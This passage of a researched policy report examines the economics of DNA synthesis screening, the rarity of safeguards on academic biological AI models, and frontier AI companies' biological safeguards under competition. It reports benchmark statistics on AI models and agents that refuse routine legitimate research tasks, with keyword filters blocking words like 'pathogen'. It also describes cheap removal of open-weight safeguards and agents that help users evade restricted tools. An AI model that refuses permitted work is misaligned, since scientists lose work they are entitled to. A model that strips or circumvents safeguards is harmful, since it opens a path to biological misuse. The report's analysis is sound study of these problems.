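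Flagged orders cost more because someone with biological training has to investigate them. An industry representative told Williams and Kane that at least one company employed a team of PhD-level reviewers, which "allegedly" added more than 1 percent to its bottom line (presumably meaning its costs). This is a second-hand claim about one company, and there is no published average for the time or money a flagged order takes.

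*Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) provides the best evidence on how suppliers see these costs. It draws on interviews in late 2023 with 18 organisations, including fourteen consortium members and the consortium itself. Three suppliers with their own screening databases said the process was not too costly. The other established members said the cost was noticeable, and a few said time was the largest part because human review slows orders. Many still thought the cost was reasonable compared with that of making something dangerous. The study gives no dollar amounts or average delay.

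Refused sales probably make up a small part of the cost of screening. Suppliers that had reported a suspicious order to the authorities told Kane and Parker they had done so only once or twice. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, told Gerhard that flagged orders almost always have a legitimate use. Most of the expense therefore comes from clearing harmless orders. Suppliers may also lose some of these customers, who get tired of waiting, but nobody has published a count.

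The burden of screening grows as DNA gets cheaper, because expert time does not. When the government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making short DNA strands. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) had already noted doubts about whether suppliers could keep screening orders.

### What have screening tools changed?

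Early screeners often built their own systems around BLAST, a free US government program that finds similarities between sequences. But BLAST does not come with a list of dangerous sequences, and a small company may struggle to build one. Five of the suppliers Kane and Parker interviewed paid for a ready-made service instead, most commonly from the US companies Aclid and Battelle. Three suppliers said that running their own system saved money, while two said that using outside contractors did. Which option is cheaper may depend on how many orders a company handles.

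Two free tools have since lowered the cost of the sequence check. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, compares orders with a database of hazards while both remain encrypted. This keeps customers' designs secret and stops anyone from reading the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The Common Mechanism is open-source software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. IFP argues that no supplier in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, agree that free tools have significantly reduced the cost of compliance.

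Some evidence suggests that the cost of screening was an obstacle. The large supplier that stayed out of the consortium because of its thin margins was interested in taking part in the Common Mechanism. But free software alone is not enough to establish whether a customer has a good reason to order a pathogen gene, and suppliers must still do that check, which is the most expensive part of screening.

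Software also cannot settle disagreements about what counts as dangerous. A consortium working group tried to classify a set of sequences as harmless or potentially dangerous. Members agreed on 76.4 percent of them, disagreed on 5.1 percent, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. Beal and Alexanian point out that a cautious supplier may lose legitimate customers who think its judgement too strict. Suppliers can therefore compete by screening more leniently or by not screening at all. Industry and outside experts are now writing a shared standard, which would remove some of the incentive to do so.

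A screening system also costs money every year. The consortium's protocol calls for annual updates to its pathogen database, and each new type of product needs its own checks. Developers had to patch their software after a 2025 study in *Science* showed that AI-redesigned proteins could evade it.

A supplier that stops paying for such updates to save money may face no immediate consequence. The consortium tests a company's screening when it joins but does not require another test afterwards, and customers would be unlikely to notice a decline. Only seven of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their own systems regularly or at random. Some of the others said that automation made this unnecessary, or that staff would notice errors while reviewing flagged orders. Those reviews can reveal false alarms but not dangerous orders that the software failed to flag.

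### Do companies that skip screening win orders?

Gammack calls the present screening arrangement largely an honour system, in which responsible companies have agreed on how to behave and asked each other to comply. He argues that some supplier will eventually choose certain revenue over voluntary guidance. One such company can undermine all the others' screening, because customers they refuse can order from it. He therefore wants Congress to make screening mandatory.

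The argument is plausible, but Gammack does not name an order that his company or any other lost to a supplier that skips screening, and neither do others who make the same point. Beal and Alexanian write that suppliers risk losing customers who prefer faster delivery and less review. IFP says that suppliers who screen lose business to those who don't, but gives no example or estimate. The two-supplier example in the previous section assumed that ten orders in 100 would move to the company that skipped screening, but nobody has published the real number.

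The behaviour of consortium members suggests that the commercial disadvantage of screening may be small, at least for them. In late 2023 their protocol required them to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. Only six of the members that Kane and Parker interviewed used that limit, and the rest screened shorter sequences or every order. Shorter limits produce more false alarms, so these companies had accepted extra work and delay that the consortium did not require. Some may have been preparing for the government's new 50-nucleotide recommendation, but that was voluntary too. Seven organisations also passed on part of the cost of screening or export paperwork to their customers, which would be hard to do if buyers left at the first price increase.

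These interviews probably give too favourable a picture. Kane and Parker contacted 56 organisations, and most of those that declined or did not reply never explained their practices. They warn that screening in the wider industry may be much less rigorous. Suppliers may also be unaware of the sales they lose, because customers who go elsewhere seldom explain why.

The record therefore supports a narrower version of Gammack's claim. Cost has kept some suppliers, including at least one large company, from starting to screen, but there is little evidence that competition has forced suppliers to stop. Most of the largest companies kept screening for well over a decade, although the simple two-supplier game predicts that they would stop.

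That game leaves out several motives that may explain this. A supplier that sold DNA for an attack would face a scandal, and possibly prosecution if the sequence was controlled. The industry also feared that an incident would lead to harsh regulation, and *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says suppliers still fear this. Many people in the business also understand the danger and do not want to contribute to it. These motives are probably strongest in large, well-known companies, which would fit the weaker record of small suppliers.

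Screening can also win orders. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US federal grants. This is the clearest reported case of customers changing a supplier's practice, but it happened because of the 2024 funding condition. Carter told Gerhard that she no longer considered US screening voluntary once the condition was announced, since nearly every life sciences institution in the country receives some federal money. The record of voluntary screening is therefore most informative for the years before 2024.

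### Are large suppliers protecting themselves?

Companies that already screen orders have a commercial reason to support a legal requirement. They have paid for their screening systems, so a new rule would cost them little but would cost rivals that don't screen much more. Beal and Alexanian, who favour enforceable rules, say these would give early adopters a competitive advantage. Hopkins warns that large companies find compliance easier and that regulation could entrench them.

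How much a small supplier would suffer depends on which screening costs are fixed. A proprietary database or a permanent team of reviewers costs much less per order when a company fills thousands of orders a week. Free software removes much of large companies' advantage, a point Franz and colleagues make in reply to the charge of regulatory capture. Routine customer checks cost about the same per customer for companies of any size, but a small company may have nobody on staff who can judge a difficult case.

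Interview participants ranged from labs with fewer than ten people to multinationals. The new companies planned stricter sequence checks on average than the established ones, which is also somewhat reassuring. Kane and Parker suggest that new companies may have more time for these checks because they receive fewer orders. If so, the hardest period may come later, when orders increase faster than a company can hire reviewers.

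## Do academic builders of biological AI models add safeguards?

Few academic builders add safeguards, judging by their publications. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026). Only 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard. Sentinel Bio, which also funds work on DNA screening, commissioned the survey.

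The researchers began with about 34,000 candidate papers. Language models discarded those that did not present a biological AI model and extracted the details of the rest. A safeguard had to be a step the developers had taken, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data. Merely stating that the benefits outweighed the risks did not count. People then checked every safeguard the language models had found and reviewed 72 prominent biological AI models by hand.

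The 3.2 percent figure overstates how common safeguards are in academic work, because the sample includes frontier language models. Of those, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models. The survey's percentages imply that about 17 of roughly 1,170 biology-specific models had any safeguards. About eleven of the 17 had technical measures added after training to prevent hazardous outputs, six were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences, and one had a filter on requests or outputs while it was running. Some had more than one of these safeguards. Only 3 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities before release, and most of those were frontier language models.

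The true share may be somewhat higher. The software read papers, so it could miss a safeguard that a lab described only on its website, and people did not recheck most of the models for which it found no safeguards. Universities built the vast majority of the models, but Epoch AI does not give a separate rate for university-built models.

Villalobos and Atanasov reported a similar figure for an earlier edition in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), with safeguards in fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 3 percent of 375 tools, probably from the same dataset. The two editions cover different kinds of models, so comparing them cannot show whether practice has improved.

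### How many of these models need a safeguard?

Many biological AI models could do little harm, and a model that helps design a stable industrial enzyme may not need a safeguard. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the models that need one. Their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025, found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment. The assessors considered what someone could do by misusing each tool, and how mature and available the tool was.

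RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should get case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

The index recorded how open the tools were but did not count safeguards. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source. Across all 57 tools, the assessors found no correlation between dangerous abilities and accessibility. If developers had been restricting their most dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to obtain than the rest.

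### Why a university lab leaves safeguards out

Academic credit depends partly on reuse. Epoch AI's criteria for a prominent model include more than 100 citations, publication in *Nature* or *Science*, and more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Open release makes reuse easier. About 58 percent of the models in the survey came with open code for running them, 46 percent came with their training data, and 23 percent had open weights. Even without the weights, outsiders can sometimes rebuild a small model from its code and data. Developers restricted access to an interface they controlled for 3.8 percent of the models.

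Safeguards also take work that does little for a scientist's career. Suppose a lab of six people builds a model that predicts how mutations change a virus and decides to check everyone who wants to use it. If 200 researchers apply and each check takes half an hour, the checks take 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. A company can give this job to its security staff, but a small lab has none, so the work may fall to a doctoral student who needs the time for her thesis. She will also leave in a few years, and the lab will still be receiving applications.

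Grants for building models seldom include money for misuse testing, and reviewers seldom ask for the testing. Even a conscientious lab may not know what to test or which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says no expert-backed framework identifies the risky datasets, so developers have to decide for themselves (Newsmax, *Scientists*, 2026).

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall an open-source tool or effectively restrict it once they have released it. If a lab discovers a dangerous ability in its released model, it can remove the download link, but existing copies will still work, whereas a DNA supplier that discovers a weakness in its screening can fix it before the next order. The best time to test a model is therefore just before release, which is also when a lab has most reason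 to worry that someone else will publish first.

### What some builders did anyway

The builders of Evo 2 excluded viral data, assessed the model's risks and tested it for dangerous abilities before release. Google DeepMind restricted its protein-design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Villalobos and Atanasov also found more safeguards among the most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, and ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. These developers are companies or well-funded institutes. Their models attract more scrutiny and they can afford safety staff, so they may not be a good guide to what an ordinary university lab would do.

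Evo 2 and ESM3 are the best-known cases of data exclusion. Evo 2's training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens when it trained the open-weights version of ESM3.

Both models became worse at virology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that ESM3's scores on virus-related benchmarks fell noticeably, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Fitness here means how well a virus with a given mutation functions and reproduces. The poor scores are evidence that the safeguard worked, but they also mean the models are less useful for legitimate virology research. The later retraining of Evo 2 showed that the effect of excluding data may not last once a model's weights are open.

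Exclusion nevertheless fits academic incentives better than most safeguards. A lab makes the decision once, before training, and can still publish on time with open weights. It doesn't have to vet users or run a server for years. Filtering requests requires the developer to keep control of the model, which may explain why only one of the 17 biology-specific models with safeguards used this safeguard.

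In March 2024, more than 90 researchers who design proteins with AI signed a statement of voluntary commitments called *Responsible AI x Biodesign*. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They also said that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm.

No public audit of the signatories appears to exist, so it is hard to say whether they have kept their commitments. Epoch AI's database does not record who signed, but every model in it came out after the statement. If only 1.4 percent of the biology-specific models had safeguards, the statement has not made safeguards common across the field. It may still have changed where the signatories buy DNA, which the survey did not measure.

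### Built-in safeguards and what they cost researchers

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* focuses on building technical protections into models and managing access to them. Chan and colleagues list several technical protections that developers have tried besides data exclusion. NTI's managed-access framework, which NTI summarises in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, combines risk levels, tiers of access and checks on whether users are legitimate.

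| Safeguard | What the developer does | Likely cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Trains selected knowledge about viruses out of a finished model | Poorer predictions for virologists |
| Screening requests and outputs | Checks what users ask for and what the model generates | False alarms, and no private copy of the model to modify |
| Weight locking | Makes it harder for further training to bring back a dangerous ability | Possible trouble adapting the model to legitimate tasks |
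| Tiered access | Checks users more closely when a tool is riskier | Applications, waiting and less privacy |

Biologists often adapt one another's models, so weight locking could hinder research if it blocked useful adaptations along with dangerous ones. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adaptations of an earlier one, and 58 of those started from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

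It is also unclear how strong these protections can become. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found, in tests of general-purpose open-weight models, that removing the safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. She would like tamper-resistant safeguards but is unsure whether anyone will achieve them. For tools under managed access, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that general-purpose AI agents might help users replicate a restricted tool or get around its safeguards.

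### Restricting the data instead of the model

Data controls would apply before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
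| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that could infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered forms of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans than known natural ones |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted. Controls would tighten at each higher level and would cover newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

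For the most sensitive data, the proposal recommends trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists run their code on the data and take out only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems. In England, for example, OpenSAFELY lets scientists analyse patient records without taking them away. But these systems are still unproven for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

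Researchers would lose some convenience because they would need to prove who they are, work without an ordinary internet connection and install only approved software. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, they could not take its raw weights out of the system. This rule would protect the public from a leak, but it would also prevent the lab from publishing an open model and earning the citations it would bring.

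Some of the lighter controls also have drawbacks. Institutions often resist detailed access logs because of the paperwork. Confidential computing, which hides data even from the administrators of the machine that processes it, requires special hardware that few academics have. Download limits would cause less trouble because most research does not require bulk downloads.

Under the proposal, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible for a serious outbreak so that scientists could share results immediately. The system could also make open models easier to defend. If outsiders could not get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability, a developer could publish a model's weights with less worry.

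The weakest part of the proposal is its assumption about which data matter most. The higher levels focus on experiments that link a virus's sequence to its behaviour, because a sequence alone may not reveal how dangerous a virus is. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, much of the dangerous knowledge could come from data at the lowest restricted level, and the levels would need revising.

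### What the July 2026 research policy asks about AI

The US government can influence university labs through federal grants, but its new research policy makes little use of this influence for AI models. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This research makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or escape immunity, and could have serious consequences for society. The policy replaced the government's 2024 rules on dangerous pathogen research.

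Before applying for funding, a lead scientist must state in writing whether a project meets or might meet the definition. Borderline projects need a risk assessment by the scientist's institution and then a review by an independent panel, which should take no more than 90 days where practicable. The government can withdraw funding from people or institutions that break the rules and bar them from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

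The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make something designed on a computer.

Under this policy, a university lab can train a model to suggest changes to a virus and publish the weights without a risk assessment. If the lab then applies for a grant to build one of the suggested viruses, it has to go through the review. But the policy doesn't cover a stranger who downloads the model and has no federal money, so the review offers no protection against the kind of user that safeguards are meant to stop.

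The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but it has not told model builders to test their models, exclude data or restrict access. The November 2026 policy on buying DNA puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Whether AI laws apply to those developers is a separate question.

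### What could change academic practice?

A **funding condition** on the models themselves could build on the July policy. Scientists already have to make a written statement about dangerous experiments, so a funder could ask a similar question about a proposed model's training data and abilities. The funder could also pay for testing and allow time for it in the grant. Every lab with the same kind of grant would then face the same delay, so a careful lab would be less likely to be beaten to publication. Labs with other funders could still publish first, and the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries.

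**Journals and conferences** could reach scientists regardless of who funds them. The July policy recommends, but does not require, that journals consider special review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and it concerns biological experiments more than AI models. The 2024 submission checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors whether they had described safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, but answering no was not in itself a reason for rejection. A journal that went further on its own might lose papers to its rivals, much as a DNA supplier may lose orders if it screens them and its competitors don't. A common rule across the leading journals would be more likely to work, because few scientists would give up publishing in all of them to avoid it.

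**Evaluation services** would help labs that are willing to test but don't know how. RAND is developing a calculator as part of its Risk Index Observatory, a public website that will track biological AI tools. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and release plans, and the calculator will estimate its risk and point them to voluntary safeguards. It will not certify that a model is safe. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A public lab like this could test university models for free, though this one's announced partners are large AI companies.

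**Credit for safety work** could come from treating a model's risk assessment as a citable publication. But publishing a detailed description of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from its public database for this reason and shares them only on request. A funder could still see the full assessment and consider it when awarding the next grant.

Each of these measures can be useful without reaching every lab. Many biologists adapt a few widely used models, so safeguards in those models could affect a large share of later work. But a lab that adapts one of them can add data its builders left out, so the most dangerous data would still need protection.

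### The case for keeping models open

Defenders of open models point to their scientific value. Open weights let researchers examine a model, repeat its results and run it without depending on another organisation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe a model that helped researchers design more stable versions of a protein from H5N1 bird flu. A strict filter on virus data could obstruct such work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that experts have made a similar objection to the July research policy, warning that limits on carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

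Restrictions would also affect some scientists more than others. A researcher at a famous university can easily prove her credentials and may have a compliance office to handle the forms, while someone at a small institution in a poorer country may have neither advantage, even if he studies a virus that is spreading nearby. The scientists who called for data controls in *Science* in February 2026 asked governments not to exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries.

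The risk is uncertain. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. Evo 2's sequences still lack some important features of natural genomes, and turning any design into a working virus takes laboratory skill. A restriction imposed now could slow useful research to prevent something that current models cannot do. But waiting for proof is also risky, because developers cannot take back an open model if a later study finds that it is dangerous.

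The case for openness is strongest for the 29 advanced tools that the Global Risk Index found no immediate reason to act on, and for the vast majority of biological data. It is weaker for the 13 red tools. Anyone can already obtain eight of the 13 in full, so new restrictions would do more to control the successors of those eight than the tools themselves.

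## Do AI companies keep their biological safeguards when rivals press?

Leading AI companies have added biological safeguards since 2025 and kept them, although some of their models now refuse dangerous questions less often. Their promises about future safeguards have been less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough, citing competition as the main reason.

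### What the companies have added

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), with its model Claude Opus 4. According to the company's voluntary rulebook, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the set now includes classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and tighter security. Security matters because anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the classifiers.

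In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, an earlier version of the classifiers raised the computing needed to answer users by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so it may be larger for those who do.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological capability. OpenAI's own rules require extra safeguards at that level. The company called the classification a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

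The companies kept making such judgements in 2026. *BioTIER* summarises several of them:

- **Anthropic** applied safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make a known type of biological weapon. It judged that the model could not yet do the same for experts pursuing a new one.
- **OpenAI** kept the "High" classification for GPT-5.5.
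- **Google DeepMind** placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for biological and similar weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach a lower alert level, and the company added precautionary safeguards to both.

Each company writes its own thresholds and grades its own models, so these results are hard to compare. Rivals have also worked together through the Frontier Model Forum on a laboratory trial, which found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant overall benefit. Such joint research avoids some of the competitive problem because no company falls behind by paying for it alone.

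Some safeguards have improved since their introduction. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of its reward programmes on biological weapons between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, almost three months early, though the company assessed its own work. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

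Delaying a release is probably the safeguard that sets a company back most against its rivals. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It has also postponed the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. Both facts appear in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise sceptical of the company. Misuse includes cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much of either delay was due to biological risks.

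### What Anthropic's policy revision gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company would pause if it could not build those measures in time. The version of February 24, 2026 removed this unconditional promise.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

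The race models give the argument some support, because in them rivals slow down only partly when one lab slows down alone. But every developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A firm pledge can also put pressure on competitors to make their own, and a company that withdraws its pledge loses that influence.

The revision left the existing biological safeguards in place. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

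| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
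| Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and share warnings with policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded groups, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels on a scale developed by RAND |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its recommendation for the industry in the first row. It makes no such statement about the second row, where the safeguards would be more expensive. Competition has therefore weakened Anthropic's promises about the next level of danger more than those about the present level.

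In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote the threshold in the second row, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. That may be true, but a company that sets its own threshold can move it as its models approach it.

### Clauses about rivals

The current policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
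- **All close competitors have strong safeguards.** It will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost.** It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore become able to help design a new biological weapon without triggering either commitment. The company could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

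The second commitment is a form of conditional cooperation, like a DNA supplier's promise to screen orders if its rivals do. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless developer can keep it from taking effect. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a comparison with its competitors if it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models create much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

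OpenAI's rules, as revised in April 2025, contain a more direct exception, under which the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition still ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of a less careful company.

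### How much do refusals differ?

Outsiders can test what a model refuses without the company's permission, which makes such tests a useful check on the company's promises. One test, BioTIER, has 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Of these, 249 concern information that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as ways around synthesis screening, and 149 concern research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The researchers think a model should refuse these 398 questions for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless.

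Fifty-two models from ten developers each received every question ten times. Three smaller AI models then judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. A warning followed by a real answer counted as an answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous questions, 96.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest, 5.6 percent. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok reasoning models mostly refused between 65 and 80 percent, while three models from the French company Mistral refused about 10 percent. Among open-weights models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 percent.

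Open-weights models are harder to safeguard because users can leave out the developer's classifier and, as Steph Guerra's tests showed, cheaply remove the safeguards in the model itself. A competitor that publishes its weights may therefore offer customers something a careful developer can't match without giving up most of its safeguards.

A person looking for dangerous information needs only one model that will answer and is good enough to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total to only 388. A strict company's refusals therefore protect the public less than they would if its rivals also refused. Those refusals still have value, because the most capable models may answer correctly where weaker ones make mistakes. BioTIER did not check whether the answers were right.

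The spread in refusal rates also exaggerates the difference in caution between companies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1 percent of the questions, because the company puts its strongest safeguards on its most capable models. Some developers may also think that a virologist should get answers about research with both good and bad uses. A model that refused all 249 questions in the most dangerous group and answered the other 149 would have a refusal rate of 63 percent. This disagreement could explain much of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't explain a refusal rate of 6 or 10 percent.

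Refusal rates rose between model generations at both Google and OpenAI, whereas a simple race to the bottom would predict a steady decline. Google's rates were about 9 to 12 percent for the Gemini 2.5 series and 45 to 54 percent in the first tests of the next generation. OpenAI's were 11 to 26 percent for the GPT-4 series and 47 to 73 percent for the GPT-5 series. Changes over shorter periods were less consistent. The researchers retested four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first test.

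| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The xAI and OpenAI models became more permissive, while Google's Gemini became much stricter. Filters outside the model accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in the first test and almost all of them in July, which suggests that Google had added a classifier or switched one on. Gemini still answered about as many harmless questions as before. The xAI and OpenAI models may have become more permissive because of commercial pressure, an attempt to reduce false alarms, or a technical change, but the test cannot show which.

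Under voluntary standards, a company can greatly improve its safeguards or weaken them within weeks, and customers may not notice either change. BioTIER's public tracker makes these changes easier to see. But it tests models only with single, straightforward questions, so a high score does not mean that a model resists jailbreaking.

Competition is also a poor explanation for one weakness that nearly all the models share. Most answered every question on one dangerous topic, which the researchers kept secret, and even the four strictest often answered. Developers seem to have overlooked the topic or failed to recognise it as dangerous.

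### What strict refusals cost scientists

In BioTIER, most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent. Most of the questions it refused were close to dangerous subjects.

The burden looks much greater in tests based on real research. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to provide proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, and the agent could discover that the protein was toxic only by inspecting an attached file.

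The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, some with two sets of agent software, for a total of 16 combinations. These refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds most often.

Most refusals came from filters that blocked a request before the agent could examine the data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4 percent. The filters apparently reacted to words such as "pathogen" in the request. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the stricter systems were more sensitive to such words rather than better at recognising danger.

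The comparison is deliberately difficult for a filter because the routine tasks often contained alarming words, while the writers of the hazardous ones tried to avoid them. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of them. Still, refusals can be especially harmful for agents because one blocked step may ruin a whole analysis. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being blocked by mistake, a ten-step analysis has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

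According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic responded to false alarms in August 2026 by cutting the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its top model, by about 85 percent, while continuing to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the change helped scientists without adding much danger. But the 85 percent figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through. The company's motive is also hard to judge from outside, because a company might loosen a filter either to avoid losing customers to rivals or to stop inconveniencing good scientists.

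### Why companies asked to slow down together

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and worsen AI's risks, including bioterrorism. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. AI was improving so quickly that he wanted developers to slow down so that their safety work could catch up. Employees of frontier AI companies also called for coordinated pacing in an open letter that year.

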